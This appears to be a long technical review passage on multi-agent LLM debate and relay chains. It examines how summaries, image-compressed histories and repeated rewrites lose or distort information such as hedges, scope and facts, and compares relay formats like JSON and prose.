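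The instructor's discussions went on longer in only one case, the discharge task with all agents speaking at once. Those discussions averaged 2.04 rounds, which means many of the agents did read a summary. Accuracy was 46.2%, 4.5 points lower than when agents read the last round in full.

The savings on the discharge task also come mostly from stopping early. With a fixed order, the instructor's debates used 25% fewer input tokens than debates with the last round in full, but only about 5% fewer per round (roughly 4,730 against 4,980).

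The agents' own summaries allow a cleaner comparison because the agents ran the discussion themselves in both versions. On fact-checking, the summaries raised accuracy by 14.0 points when the agents spoke in a fixed order, 32.1 points when they all spoke at once and 9.1 points when the order was random. On the discharge task, accuracy changed by +2.0, −4.5 and +1.5 points, respectively.

But these agents read their summaries in addition to the last round. Agents without summaries saw only the last round, so if one quoted the decisive sentence in round 1 and nobody repeated it in round 2, the others could not see it in round 3. The summaries probably helped by preserving such sentences, which a copy of the full history would also do. Wang and colleagues did not test a full history, so their results are better evidence for remembering earlier rounds than for condensing them.

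Having every agent write its own summary was expensive. At GPT-4o's price ratio, where an output token cost four times as much as an input token, these summaries made fact-checking with a fixed order 50% more expensive and the discharge task almost three times as expensive. In the most extreme case, agents wrote their own summaries and also chose whom to address. On the discharge task, they talked for an average of 9.91 rounds and read 348,035 tokens, but reached only 50.8%.

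On both tasks, a single agent given the evidence directly did better than any of the debates. On the fact-checking questions, an agent with all the evidence in its input answered 90.5% correctly and read only 283 tokens. On the discharge task, an agent with the whole record reached 57.8%, and one that read only the account of the hospital stay reached 60.8%. When the evidence is this short, a designer can copy it into one agent's input and skip the debate.

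### Text, summary or picture

Wu and colleagues had three agents debate for five rounds and then vote, and changed only the form of the debate's history. The agents read either the full text of all earlier rounds, a summary that a model rewrote after each round, or a picture of the text.

Wu and colleagues' system, DebateOCR, gives the debating model a picture of the debate. Code prints the debate onto an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with a label for each agent and a line between rounds. Existing image-recognition networks process the image, and a small additional network converts their output into 256 tokens for the debating model, however long the debate becomes. They trained only this small network, by having the debating model reproduce the printed text from the image.

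A debate on school maths with InternVL-8B used 59,200 tokens with full text, 18,000 with summaries and 4,500 with pictures. The table gives the accuracy for each, in the same order.

| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-8B | 67.5%, 68.5%, 70.5% | 42.5%, 43.1%, 44.2% | 22.1%, 23.3%, 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.6%, 80.2%, 81.3% | 44.8%, 45.1%, 46.8% | 32.6%, 33.8%, 34.8% |
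| Llama-3.2-11B | 78.2%, 78.8%, 79.8% | 45.2%, 46.7%, 47.1% | 33.0%, 33.9%, 34.4% |
| Pixtral-12B | 79.4%, 81.5%, 82.8% | 49.2%, 51.8%, 53.6% | 36.4%, 37.9%, 38.3% |

Summaries beat full text in all twelve comparisons, by 0.3 to 2.6 points (1.3 on average). Pictures beat summaries in eleven of the twelve.

However, the full text was at a disadvantage because Wu and colleagues had to cut it in round 5. The agents with "full" text were missing part of the debate, while the agents with summaries had a condensed version of all of it. The missing part could easily account for the average gap of 1.3 points, and a model with a larger context window would not have had this problem.

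There are other reasons for caution. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25% right, and InternVL-8B scored below that in every condition. The paper also gives two very different results for what appears to be the same experiment. Qwen2.5-VL-7B with pictures scores 46.8% on competition maths in the main comparison, but 76.3% in a test of different image sizes, with the same image size and the same number of agents and rounds.

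The summaries saved tokens but not time. On school maths, a debate between InternVL-8B agents took 145.7 seconds with full text, 154.2 seconds with summaries and 64.7 seconds with pictures. Debates with summaries were about 6% slower than those with full text for every model and benchmark. A model reads much faster than it writes, and the agents cannot start the next round until the summary is ready.

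Wu and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for why a group can tolerate a lossy history. Suppose a compressed history keeps the information an agent needs with probability p, where p is more than one half, and suppose the histories of K agents succeed or fail independently. Then the probability that at least half of the agents have what they need is at least

1 − e^(−2K(p − ½)²).

This lower limit rises towards 1 as the number of agents grows. For three agents and p = 0.9, the limit is only 62%, but the exact probability is 97.2%. All three agents have the information with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and exactly two have it with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243.

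The argument assumes that the agents' omissions are independent. If all the agents read the same summary, they all miss the same things, and the probability stays at 90%. The same applies to DebateOCR, where the agents share one picture. Separate summaries come closer to meeting this assumption, although summaries of the same text by the same model probably tend to leave out the same points. A designer therefore has to choose between a shared summary, which takes little compute but whose omissions affect every agent, and separate summaries, which offer some protection but take more compute than copying the latest round.

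Summaries did better than copied text in all 24 comparisons made by Subramaniam and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues. In both studies, the copied text may have been at a disadvantage, either because of how the agents were trained or because the text had been cut. The results make it unlikely that summaries do much harm when small models debate questions with short, checkable answers. But they are weak evidence that a summary is better than a complete copy, and they do not cover debates whose answer is a long or carefully qualified text.

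### Summaries for a judge

Some debate systems summarise only for the judge. Wu and colleagues argue that long transcripts make judging harder because the judge must find the relevant points among so much text. They did not test this, because their own debates end in a vote. The instructor in Wang and colleagues' experiment decides the outcome, but it follows the discussion directly rather than through someone else's summary.

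A direct test would give the same judge the same debates twice, once as a transcript and once as a summary. None of the experiments above did this, so the accuracy figures for debaters are the nearest evidence. These figures may not apply to judges, because a debater that reads a poor summary can still compare it with its own solution, whereas a judge that has not worked on the question may have only the summary to rely on.

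A summary saves money only if several judges read it or if the judge is a more expensive model than the summariser. In the example with six agents and four rounds, a single judge reads the 12,000-token transcript once. A summariser would have to read the same 12,000 tokens, write a 300-token summary and pass it to the judge. At the price ratio used above, this raises the cost from the price of 12,000 input tokens to that of 13,500. With a panel of five judges, a summary reduces the cost from 60,000 to 14,700.

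## What does a single rewrite change in an argument?

Researchers compare a rewritten argument with the original to find what the rewrite distorted. The accuracy of the debate's final answer is a poor measure of this distortion, because agents can reach the right answer from a distorted message, especially when each of them can solve the problem alone.

### Four kinds of change

Suppose an agent in the debate about the water main writes, "Last year's survey found that the northern half of the main lost 18% of its water, possibly because of corrosion." A rewrite could change this sentence in four ways.

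| Change | Rewritten sentence | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A detail omitted | Last year's survey found that the northern half of the main lost water, possibly because of corrosion. | The reader cannot tell how large the loss was. |
| A claim added | Last year's survey found that the northern half of the main lost 18% of its water, possibly because of corrosion, which is spreading. | Nothing in the original supports the spread. |
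| A claim broadened | The main loses 18% of its water, possibly because of corrosion. | A result for half the pipe in one year now covers the whole pipe at any time. |
| A doubtful claim made certain | Last year's survey found that the northern half of the main lost 18% of its water because of corrosion. | A guess about the cause now looks like a finding. |

One edit can make several of these changes. Deleting "the northern half of" omits a detail and also broadens the claim.

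Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021. One student argued that the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits and that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. The edit dropped "perhaps", added a condition and reversed the premise, which now supports the opposite conclusion. In another essay, GPT-5-mini replaced four specific objections to the cars with a remark that the technology is imperfect. The models also saw an expert's feedback on each draft, which may explain some of their changes but probably not the reversed premise.

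### How often "may" becomes "is"

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a rewrite changes the certainty of a claim. They gave five models 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from chest X-ray reports. Half of the X-ray sentences contained a hedge, such as "suggests". The models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the scientific findings in the style of the New York Times and simplified the X-ray findings for patients.

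GPT-5.4-mini then compared each rewrite with its original, without being told which was which, and rated on a five-point scale which text stated its main finding more confidently. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If it picked the rewrite once and the original once, the pair counted as unchanged.

To check this judge, 129 people rated 240 of the pairs. They often disagreed with one another, but the model's verdicts matched the average human verdict more closely than a typical person's did (a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34). In an early test on 100 pairs written to be equally certain, the model wrongly reported a shift in 13.

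| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

These figures count shifts towards both more and less certainty. Claude, Gemini and Qwen made claims more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them less certain, in both domains. GPT-5.4-nano was roughly balanced on science but made X-ray findings more certain three times as often as less certain. Llama was balanced on science but more often made X-ray findings less certain.

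Most of the shifts were slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only clear shifts, the rates for news rewrites fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%, though four of the five models still leaned towards more certainty. The prompts may also have raised the rates for science. The prompt for paraphrasing scientific findings included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the source, which pushes a model to replace "may" with something else. The prompt for paraphrasing X-ray sentences had no such instruction, and a summariser free to reuse the writer's words might distort an argument less.

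Shortening explains only part of the effect. Even in news rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models stated about half the findings with more certainty than the original did. A designer therefore cannot protect hedges just by allowing longer rewrites.

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token, and the main tests set it to 1. At 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, shifts became 9% to 20% more common, and most of the extra ones increased certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 altered fewer of the news findings than the smaller Haiku, 55.7% against 74.8%, but the two were nearly level on X-ray paraphrases, at 27.4% and 29.1%.

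Debate messages are usually several sentences long, so a test on longer texts is more relevant. When the models paraphrased or summarised 500 whole abstracts, they altered the certainty of 15.0% to 24.8% of the claims they kept. They raised certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. In whole X-ray findings, they altered only 2% to 5% of the sentences. People did not check the judge's verdicts on these longer texts, so these figures are less reliable than those for single sentences.

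Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output until it had rewritten every sentence five times. For scientific findings, most of the shift in certainty came in the first rewrite, but for X-ray findings, certainty kept rising. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the X-ray findings more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five, while the share it made less certain barely changed. In one case, a statement that small pockets of fluid "could be" around the lungs was reworded to say that fluid "may be present", and finally that it was present. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) likewise attributes most of the loss in handoffs between agents to summarising summaries, not to compressing a text once.

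### Findings that grow broader

A summary can keep every hedge and still claim too much. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three kinds of broad conclusion:

- a general statement with no quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective"
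- a result in the present tense, which extends a finding beyond the people in the study
- a recommendation, such as advice to use a treatment

In one example, a trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, leaving out the time limit, the doses and the comparison with a placebo.

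Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When models were simply asked to summarise the abstracts, broad conclusions appeared in 31% of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 46% by DeepSeek, 65% by ChatGPT-4o and 89% by Llama 3.3 70B. The models rarely narrowed a conclusion. ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 abstracts and narrowed those of three.

Human experts broadened conclusions less than the models did when summarising the same material. For 100 full medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee obtained the summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The conclusions in these summaries were not significantly broader than those in the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. But specialists writing for other specialists are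 a demanding comparison, and a press office might have done worse.

The study counts any departure from the source, whether or not the broader claim is true. Even changing "was associated" to "is associated" counts, so many of the cases would mislead nobody. In this study, a temperature of 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% compared with 0.7, which conflicts with the later study's result. The two studies measured different changes in mostly different models, and together they give a designer little reason to rely on temperature.

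Newer models have since replaced all ten. A follow-up survey, *Generics in science communication* (2026), found that ChatGPT-5 preferred unquantified general claims for reporting science, while the human respondents disfavoured them. The survey measured stated preferences, not how often summaries contain errors. Belem and colleagues' results on abstracts come closer to repeating the 2025 experiment, although they measure changes in certainty rather than breadth. Claude models had stayed closest to their sources in 2025, but Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 22.8% of the claims in those abstracts, nearly always increasing it.

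### What a debater can no longer see

Hedges mark the places where a writer had doubts, so they tell the other agents which steps to check first.

Suppose a conclusion depends on two independent steps, and the writer is 95% sure of one and 60% sure of the other. The argument holds with probability 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. If a rewrite turns the "may" in the weaker step into "is", a reader might trust both steps equally and arrive at 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90. The reader also has less reason to check the weaker step.

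A rewrite that drops hedges can also create disagreements. Suppose one agent writes "the loss may come from corrosion" and another writes "the loss may come from a faulty meter". These claims are compatible, but without the hedges they contradict each other, and the agents may spend a round arguing over the conflict.

Doubts can also disappear before any rewrite, when an agent leaves them out of its reply. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the next agent may then act with unwarranted confidence. A debater can avoid this by writing "possibly", but the problem returns if a rewriter deletes the word.

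Some evidence suggests that debaters respond to confidence. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two reasoning models debated questions about cause and effect, and each was more likely to change its answer when its opponent was more confident. The experiment could not separate the effect of confident wording from the effect of the confidence score each model reported, and Belem and colleagues did not run any debates. It is therefore unclear how often dropping a hedge changes a group's final answer.

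### The case for a neutral rewrite

Some of what a rewriter removes can mislead a judge. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five model judges strongly preferred answers with formatting such as headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that a dominant tone, emotive language and constant repetition can also lead debating judges towards a poor verdict, though it supports this only with selected cases. If every message were rewritten in the same plain style, a weak argument would gain less from its presentation.

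The clearest experimental support comes from *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023). A model first rewrites its input to keep only the relevant material, then answers from the rewritten version. The rewriting prompt asks it to extract the part of the text that is "unbiased and not their opinion". This made answers more factual and less likely to echo the user's opinion. According to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), the method beat ordinary prompting on question answering, maths word problems and long-form writing when the input contained opinions or irrelevant text.

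That instruction suits a question with an irrelevant opinion attached. In a debate, the reader needs the other agents' opinions and reasons, so the same prompt could delete the argument itself. The experiment supports removing irrelevant text but does not show that rewording relevant text helps.

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested rewording more directly, using 500 consumer complaints against financial firms. Each complaint came in 36 versions that imitated writers of different ages, backgrounds and levels of education. GPT-4o-mini rewrote every version in the same plain, polite, chronological style, then decided whether the customer should get nothing, a non-monetary remedy or money.

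Before the rewrite, complaints in a college-educated style received slightly more generous remedies than those in a high-school style. The rewrite reduced this gap by 94%, and the decisions remained almost as sensitive to changes in the facts. With Jev, a second system that outputs a probability for each remedy, the same rewrites reversed the gaps for age and education.

In both systems, two versions of the same complaint still led to different decisions about as often as before, probably because, as Priest suggests, a neutral rewrite is another paraphrase with its own arbitrary word choices. The complaints had no reference answers, so the experiment measured whether decisions were even-handed, not whether they were correct.

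A debate system can get some of these benefits without a rewriter. Code can strip bold type and bullet marks from a message without changing any words. But removing rhetoric requires judging which words the argument needs.

### What instructions to the rewriter change

Asking a model in general terms to be accurate can make its summary less accurate. Peters and Chin-Yee tried three prompts. One simply asked for a summary, one asked the model to work step by step, and one told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion under each prompt.

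| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Across the models and conditions in the study, asking for accuracy raised the odds of a broad conclusion by 90%, and Claude was the only model that improved.

Instructions work better when they name the property to preserve. Belem and colleagues added three instructions in turn to their prompts for paraphrasing scientific findings: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, the share of paraphrases that changed a claim's certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, averaged over the five models. For news rewrites it fell from 64.3% to 41.9%. Only the instruction about certainty made increases and decreases in certainty roughly balance.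 About two in five rewrites still changed the certainty, so a debater may read an altered message even though the changes roughly cancel out on average.

Other instructions also only partly help. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), telling models to preserve the author's voice reduced their changes to the style of personal narratives by 32%. Priest told the rewriter to keep every fact, claim and request at its original strength. Two other models then checked a sample of the neutral rewrites for changes to the facts that could affect the remedy. At least one flagged 6.5% of the sample, but both flagged only 0.2%, so the true rate is uncertain.

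*What Should Agents Say?* (2026) found that a general instruction to be concise worked poorly when agents had specialised roles, because a short message could omit what the next agent needed. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) uses a more detailed prompt for science news that specifies what a shorter text must keep, including sample sizes, confidence intervals and the difference between "may be associated with" and "causes".

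Belem and colleagues propose comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting any that change the level of certainty expressed. A debate system that does this must keep the original messages, even if the debaters never read them.

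## Does the damage grow with every further rewrite?

In a chain of rewrites, each model usually reads only the previous version, so it cannot compare that version with its source and reject it if it is distorted. A detail that one rewrite drops therefore stays lost. Some chains lose most of a text within ten rewrites, while others still keep nearly every fact after six.

### What a later rewriter cannot restore

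Suppose a survey was equally likely to find that the water main loses 6%, 12%, 18% or 24% of its water. A message that states the figure carries two bits of information, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to pick one of four. If a rewrite says only that the main loses "a lot", meaning 18% or 24%, one bit remains. A second rewriter could replace "a lot" with "18%", which would look as precise as the original but would be a guess, wrong half the time.

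Information theorists call the general rule the data-processing inequality. Let X be the original message, M₁ the first rewrite, and M₂ a rewrite of M₁ by a model that reads nothing else about X. Then

I(X; M₂) ≤ I(X; M₁).

Here I(X; M) is the mutual information between X and M, the average number of bits of information that M provides about X. In the example, the first rewrite reduces the information about the survey's figure from two bits to one, and the second rewrite cannot restore the lost bit, however it is worded.

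A rewriter can overcome this limit only with information from elsewhere, such as the original message, another agent's account of the same survey, a search result or what it already knows. A model can correct a wrong boiling point for water from memory, but not the findings of a survey it has never seen.

In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) apply the same rule to decisions. They prove that, on average, the best decision based on a rewritten message is no better than the best decision based on the original. The result holds for whole networks of agents, as long as no new evidence enters along the way.

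They also calculate how much a rewrite worsens forecasts. One measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. A rewrite raises this score by the average squared gap between the probability that the original justifies and the one that the rewrite justifies. Suppose half of the original messages justify a 90% chance of a burst pipe and the other half a 50% chance, and a rewrite makes both kinds sound alike. The best estimate from the rewrite is then always 70%, which is 20 points from what either kind of original justifies. The score worsens by 0.2² = 0.04, from 0.17 to 0.21.

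These results describe an ideal reader who extracts everything a text contains, which real models don't do. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) notes that a model may misread a message or draw the wrong inference from it even when the message contains enough evidence. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) mathematically splits the total loss into three non-negative parts, which arise before the message is sent, when the reader interprets it, and when the reader acts on that interpretation. If two readers get the same message and one does worse, the difference must arise after delivery.

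A reader of limited ability may therefore do better with less text. Deleting irrelevant material never adds information, but it can help the reader miss less of what remains, and this gain can outweigh what was deleted. That would explain why the rewriting step in *System 2 Attention* improved answers. The inequality also gives no estimate of how much a given rewrite loses. A chain of a hundred exact copies would lose nothing, so only experiments can show how much real rewrites lose.

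### A hundred round trips through another language

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, translate English passages into another language and back 100 times. The passages came from news articles, book summaries and film scripts, with 150 from each. One news item originally reported that a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car. After ten round trips through Thai, the text described a bus being fined instead. After 100, it described a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock that had caused an explosion.

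To measure the damage, a judge model split each output into atomic facts (short statements that each contain one checkable piece of information) and checked them against the original. Claims that the original does not support lower the score, but omissions do not, so a text that had lost half its facts and altered none would still score 100%.

The intermediate language made a large difference. On news articles, Llama's average rate of factual loss was 4.5 times as high through Thai as through French, and Mistral's was more than five times as high. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models had seen less Thai in training.

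Longer loops preserved little of the original. In the most complex design, each round trip went through French, Thai, Chinese and German, with Llama or Mistral chosen at random for each step. After ten round trips, or 50 translations, the original supported only 5.4% of the claims in the text. After 100 it supported 4%, a small further drop because so few supported claims were left to lose.

Agents in a debate rarely translate one another, so a second test is more relevant. Mohamed and colleagues took 30 of the news articles and told the models to rephrase them while preserving the full meaning. Factual accuracy still fell, more steadily than in the translation chains, and it had not levelled off after 100 rewrites. Llama on its own lost the least accuracy, chains that mixed Llama with Mistral lost more, and chains that also included Gemma lost the most.

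Two settings slowed the losses in translation, the first being temperature. When Llama translated through French at a temperature near zero, accuracy fell slightly in the first two round trips and then stopped falling, whereas at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. This is probably because a model near zero temperature gives almost the same output for the same input, so once a round trip returns the text it started from, every later one will too. A low temperature can stop a chain from drifting without making the first rewrite any more faithful, which may be why Belem and colleagues found no such benefit for certainty in single rewrites.

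The second setting was the prompt. Llama preserved more when told not to add, omit or modify any details than when simply asked for a translation.

### Where the texts end up

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) asked whether chains drift at random or towards particular kinds of text. They ran 50-step chains with six models and three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. For each model and instruction, they ran five chains from each of 20 human-written texts. After each step, software measured the text's length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity.

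They borrowed the idea of an attractor from research on human culture. An attractor is a state that texts approach from different starting points. To find it, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a property at the end of the chain from its value at the start:

final value = a + s × initial value.

The attractor's position is a/(1 − s), the value that a chain leaves unchanged, and its strength is 1 − s. If a = 300 characters and s = 0.4, the attractor lies at 300/0.6 = 500 characters and has a strength of 0.6. A text of 1,000 characters would then shrink to 700 after one chain and 580 after a second. If s were 1, texts would keep their differences in length and there would be no attractor.

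Instructions that left the model more freedom produced stronger attractors. They were strongest when the model continued a text and weakest when it rephrased one. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and in most chains it fell quickly to almost zero. On average, GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B made texts shorter, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer.

The result of the first step often did not predict the results of later ones. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's first outputs were less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic. A designer who tests a summariser on only one rewrite could choose the wrong model for a chain. However, the four measures describe style, so they can miss factual changes in a text that keeps its length and tone.

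In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote a 195-word news article about a library renovation and marked 26 details in it, including names, sums, dates, quotations and hedges. Gemini 3.0 Flash then passed it on 100 times. Every prompt read, "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent."

Over 100 runs, an average of 8.8 of the 26 details (34%) survived to the end, and the article shrank to about 50 words. Nearly all the loss happened in the first 20 passes. The name of the city survived every time, and dates survived 35% of the time. Hedges, quotations and percentages were among the first to disappear, and half the hedges were gone after a single pass. Ghafouri and Ferrara then asked the model to present the final text to a human reader. The number of details barely changed, as the data-processing inequality predicts, because the model had no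 other source for them.

The chains also made the texts more alike in certainty, toning down bold claims and firming up hedged ones. Ten versions of a text on artificial sweeteners started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness, and all ended near 4.4.

Two further tests come closer to a debate. In one, a text set out three views on how organisations should handle personal data. After 100 passes, an average of 0.91 of the three views remained, and only 59% of the texts still mentioned that each approach involved trade-offs. In the other, a text contained four arguments about housing or about a controversial speaker on campus, two that people tend to find persuasive and two that they do not. The final texts kept 25% of the key content of the persuasive arguments and 14% of that of the less persuasive ones. When each argument was passed on alone, the gap was small or absent.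 Merging several agents' messages into one text may therefore remove the most content from the less persuasive arguments, which are not necessarily wrong.

### What people made of the final texts

Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 people for each kind of text. Some read the original, and others read the version that had gone through 100 passes and a final rewrite for human readers.

Readers of the original library article answered four factual questions with 81% accuracy, compared with 42% for readers of the final version. The loss was very uneven. Among readers of the final version, 88% knew the level of public support and 78% knew the cost, but only 2% knew how many jobs the project would create and 1% could name the councilman who had voted against it. These readers rated their article as less informative than readers of the original rated theirs, so they had some sense that details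 were missing. The two groups supported the project about equally.

The sweetener texts, in contrast, became more convincing. On a seven-point scale, the average credibility rating rose from 3.8 to 4.4 for the most hedged kind and from 3.4 to 4.3 for the most assertive kind. Readers also thought the final versions expressed a more appropriate level of confidence. For the four arguments about the campus speaker, however, agreement that the text presented both sides fairly fell from 6.5 to 4.5 out of seven. Readers can apparently notice that a text has become thin or one-sided and still find the smoother version more believable.

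All of these chains used one model, and the fact counts come from one article. The prompt also asked for only the important parts, so the model was following instructions when it left out details.

### Told to be accurate, or not told

An instruction can also make a chain look more reliable than the model would be without it. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) makes this point in an audit of 576 studies that use language models to simulate human groups. In one of these studies, Liu and colleagues passed a message along a line of 15 agents and told each agent to convey it "as accurately as possible". According to the audit, such an experiment partly measures how well the agents follow the prompt.

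The auditors reran the chain with the instruction, without it, and with an instruction to be as inaccurate as possible in its place. They tracked how similar in meaning each message was to the original. Similarity fell significantly faster without the instruction than with it. The difference between giving no instruction and asking for inaccuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.079), but this does not prove that the two versions behave alike.

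The instruction spoils the experiment for researchers studying how people spread rumours, but a debate designer can include it. The rerun is still a useful warning about comparing chains, because two experiments can reach opposite conclusions when one prompt asks for the important parts and the other asks for everything.

### Twelve facts over six hops

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested a chain of agents that each had to pass on a complete work brief in a fixed format. Code generated the short briefs from twelve invented facts, such as who owned a task, how many days remained and which step had to come first. The first agent rewrote the brief, the second rewrote the first agent's message, and so on for six hops.

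After each hop, a strong model read only the current message and answered twelve questions, one for each fact. Code compared its answers with the facts used to generate the brief. Because the facts were invented, the model could not answer from general knowledge. This measure counts omissions as well as errors.

Zeng ran the chains with a strong model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a weak one, a compressed version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. Zeng tested five formats, one based on JSON, a text format that programs can read. The strong model relayed 100 briefs and kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format. The table compares the two models on the 50 briefs that both relayed.

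| Format | What each message looks like | Strong model: facts kept after six hops | Weak model: points lost between hops 1 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free prose | Ordinary prose with no constraints | 99.8% | 21.8 |
| Precise prose | Prose, with an instruction to convey every fact and keep numbers, names and codes verbatim | 100.0% | 14.5 |
| JSON | Six fixed headings, such as people, quantities and prohibitions | 99.7% | 4.7 |
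| Triples | Lines made up of a subject, a relation and an object | 98.5% | 20.7 |
| Key-value | Lines with a label for each fact, followed by its value | 97.7% | 14.2 |

The strong model lost few facts, and it lost most of those at the first hop, when it converted the brief into the format. With key-value lines, it dropped 2.7% of the facts at that hop and almost none afterwards. It kept losing facts only with free prose, where it lost another 0.4 points between the first and sixth hops.

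In another test, each agent had the extra work of first deciding which part of the brief was most urgent and explaining why. This made the messages 24% to 53% longer, but the share of facts kept after six hops changed by less than two percentage points in every format. Zeng did not repeat the test with the weak model, which had more room to get worse.

The weak model ended with the fewest facts in triples (61.2%) and the most in precise prose (81.7%). In JSON, it lost many facts at the first hop but few afterwards. The model had difficulty converting prose into rigid formats, so after one hop it had only 80.0% of the facts in JSON and 76.5% in key-value lines, compared with 96.2% in precise prose. But 94% of the facts that were right in JSON after the first hop were still right after the sixth, compared with 74% to 85% in the other formats.

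Zeng suggests that fixed headings help because every fact has a set place where the next agent can put it. Key-value lines are also structured but don't fix the labels, and they drifted three times as much as JSON. JSON was the only format tested with fixed headings, though, so its advantage might instead come from its nested layout or from the large amount of JSON in the model's training data.

For a strong model or a short chain, Zeng recommends precise prose. In the strong model's chains, precise prose preserved every fact with 143 tokens per message, compared with 194 for JSON. The model also used an average of 139 hidden reasoning tokens to write each message in precise prose and 574 to write each one in JSON, which brought the billed totals to 282 and 768 tokens per hop.

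For a long chain of weak models, Zeng recommends JSON despite the loss at the start. Precise prose was still about six points ahead after six hops, but it was losing 2.9 points per hop while JSON was losing only 0.9. At those rates JSON would overtake it around the ninth or tenth hop, beyond the range of the experiment. A strong model could also write the first JSON message and leave the later hops to weak models. This should avoid most of the initial loss, but nobody has tested it.

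Zeng's briefs are easier to relay than an argument. They list separate facts in simple sentences, with no chain of reasoning and few of the doubts that rewriters tend to remove. The strong model was also the grader, but a simpler check, using code to search for each fact's exact wording, gave similar results. A second strong model likewise lost little after the first hop.

### What happens to an error on the way

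An agent that relays a message faithfully will also relay its mistakes. Zeng tested this with the weak model on 40 briefs in each format. After the third hop, code replaced the name of one task's owner with another plausible name, for example changing Felix Okafor to Hassan Petrov. Each chain then continued for three more hops in two versions, one with the error and one without. In 36 of the 200 chains the correct name had already disappeared, which left 164 to compare.

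The wrong name remained after the last hop in 83% of chains with key-value lines, 97% with JSON and 100% with precise prose. In the versions without the error, the right name remained in 86% to 100% of chains, so the agents preserved true and false names about equally well. Key-value lines, the format that lost the most facts, also lost the error most often.

No agent could have corrected the name, because nothing else in the brief pointed to the right one. But agents could correct many other errors in a debate. If a message says that 35 fewer than 175 is 150, the next reader can redo the subtraction. Zeng did not test errors of this kind, or errors in facts that other facts depend on.

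The wrong name did not noticeably damage the other eleven facts in any format, but with so few chains, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. For free prose, it cannot rule out a loss of up to 13 points.

### Steady loss or early loss?

In a simple model of a chain, every hop keeps the same share of the facts it receives. If that share is 80%, then 64% of the facts remain after two hops (0.8²) and 26% after six (0.8⁶).

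The weak model's JSON chains start out like this, with 80% of the facts left after the first hop, but they still have about 75% after six. The five later hops must have kept an average of 98.8% each, since 0.80 × 0.988⁵ ≈ 0.75. Anyone who had tested only one hop and assumed that every hop loses the same share would have predicted a loss of three quarters of the facts instead of one quarter.

The library article also fits the simple model poorly. If each of the 100 passes had kept the same share of the details and the chain had still ended with 34% of them, about 21 of the 26 would have remained after 20 passes, but only about nine did.

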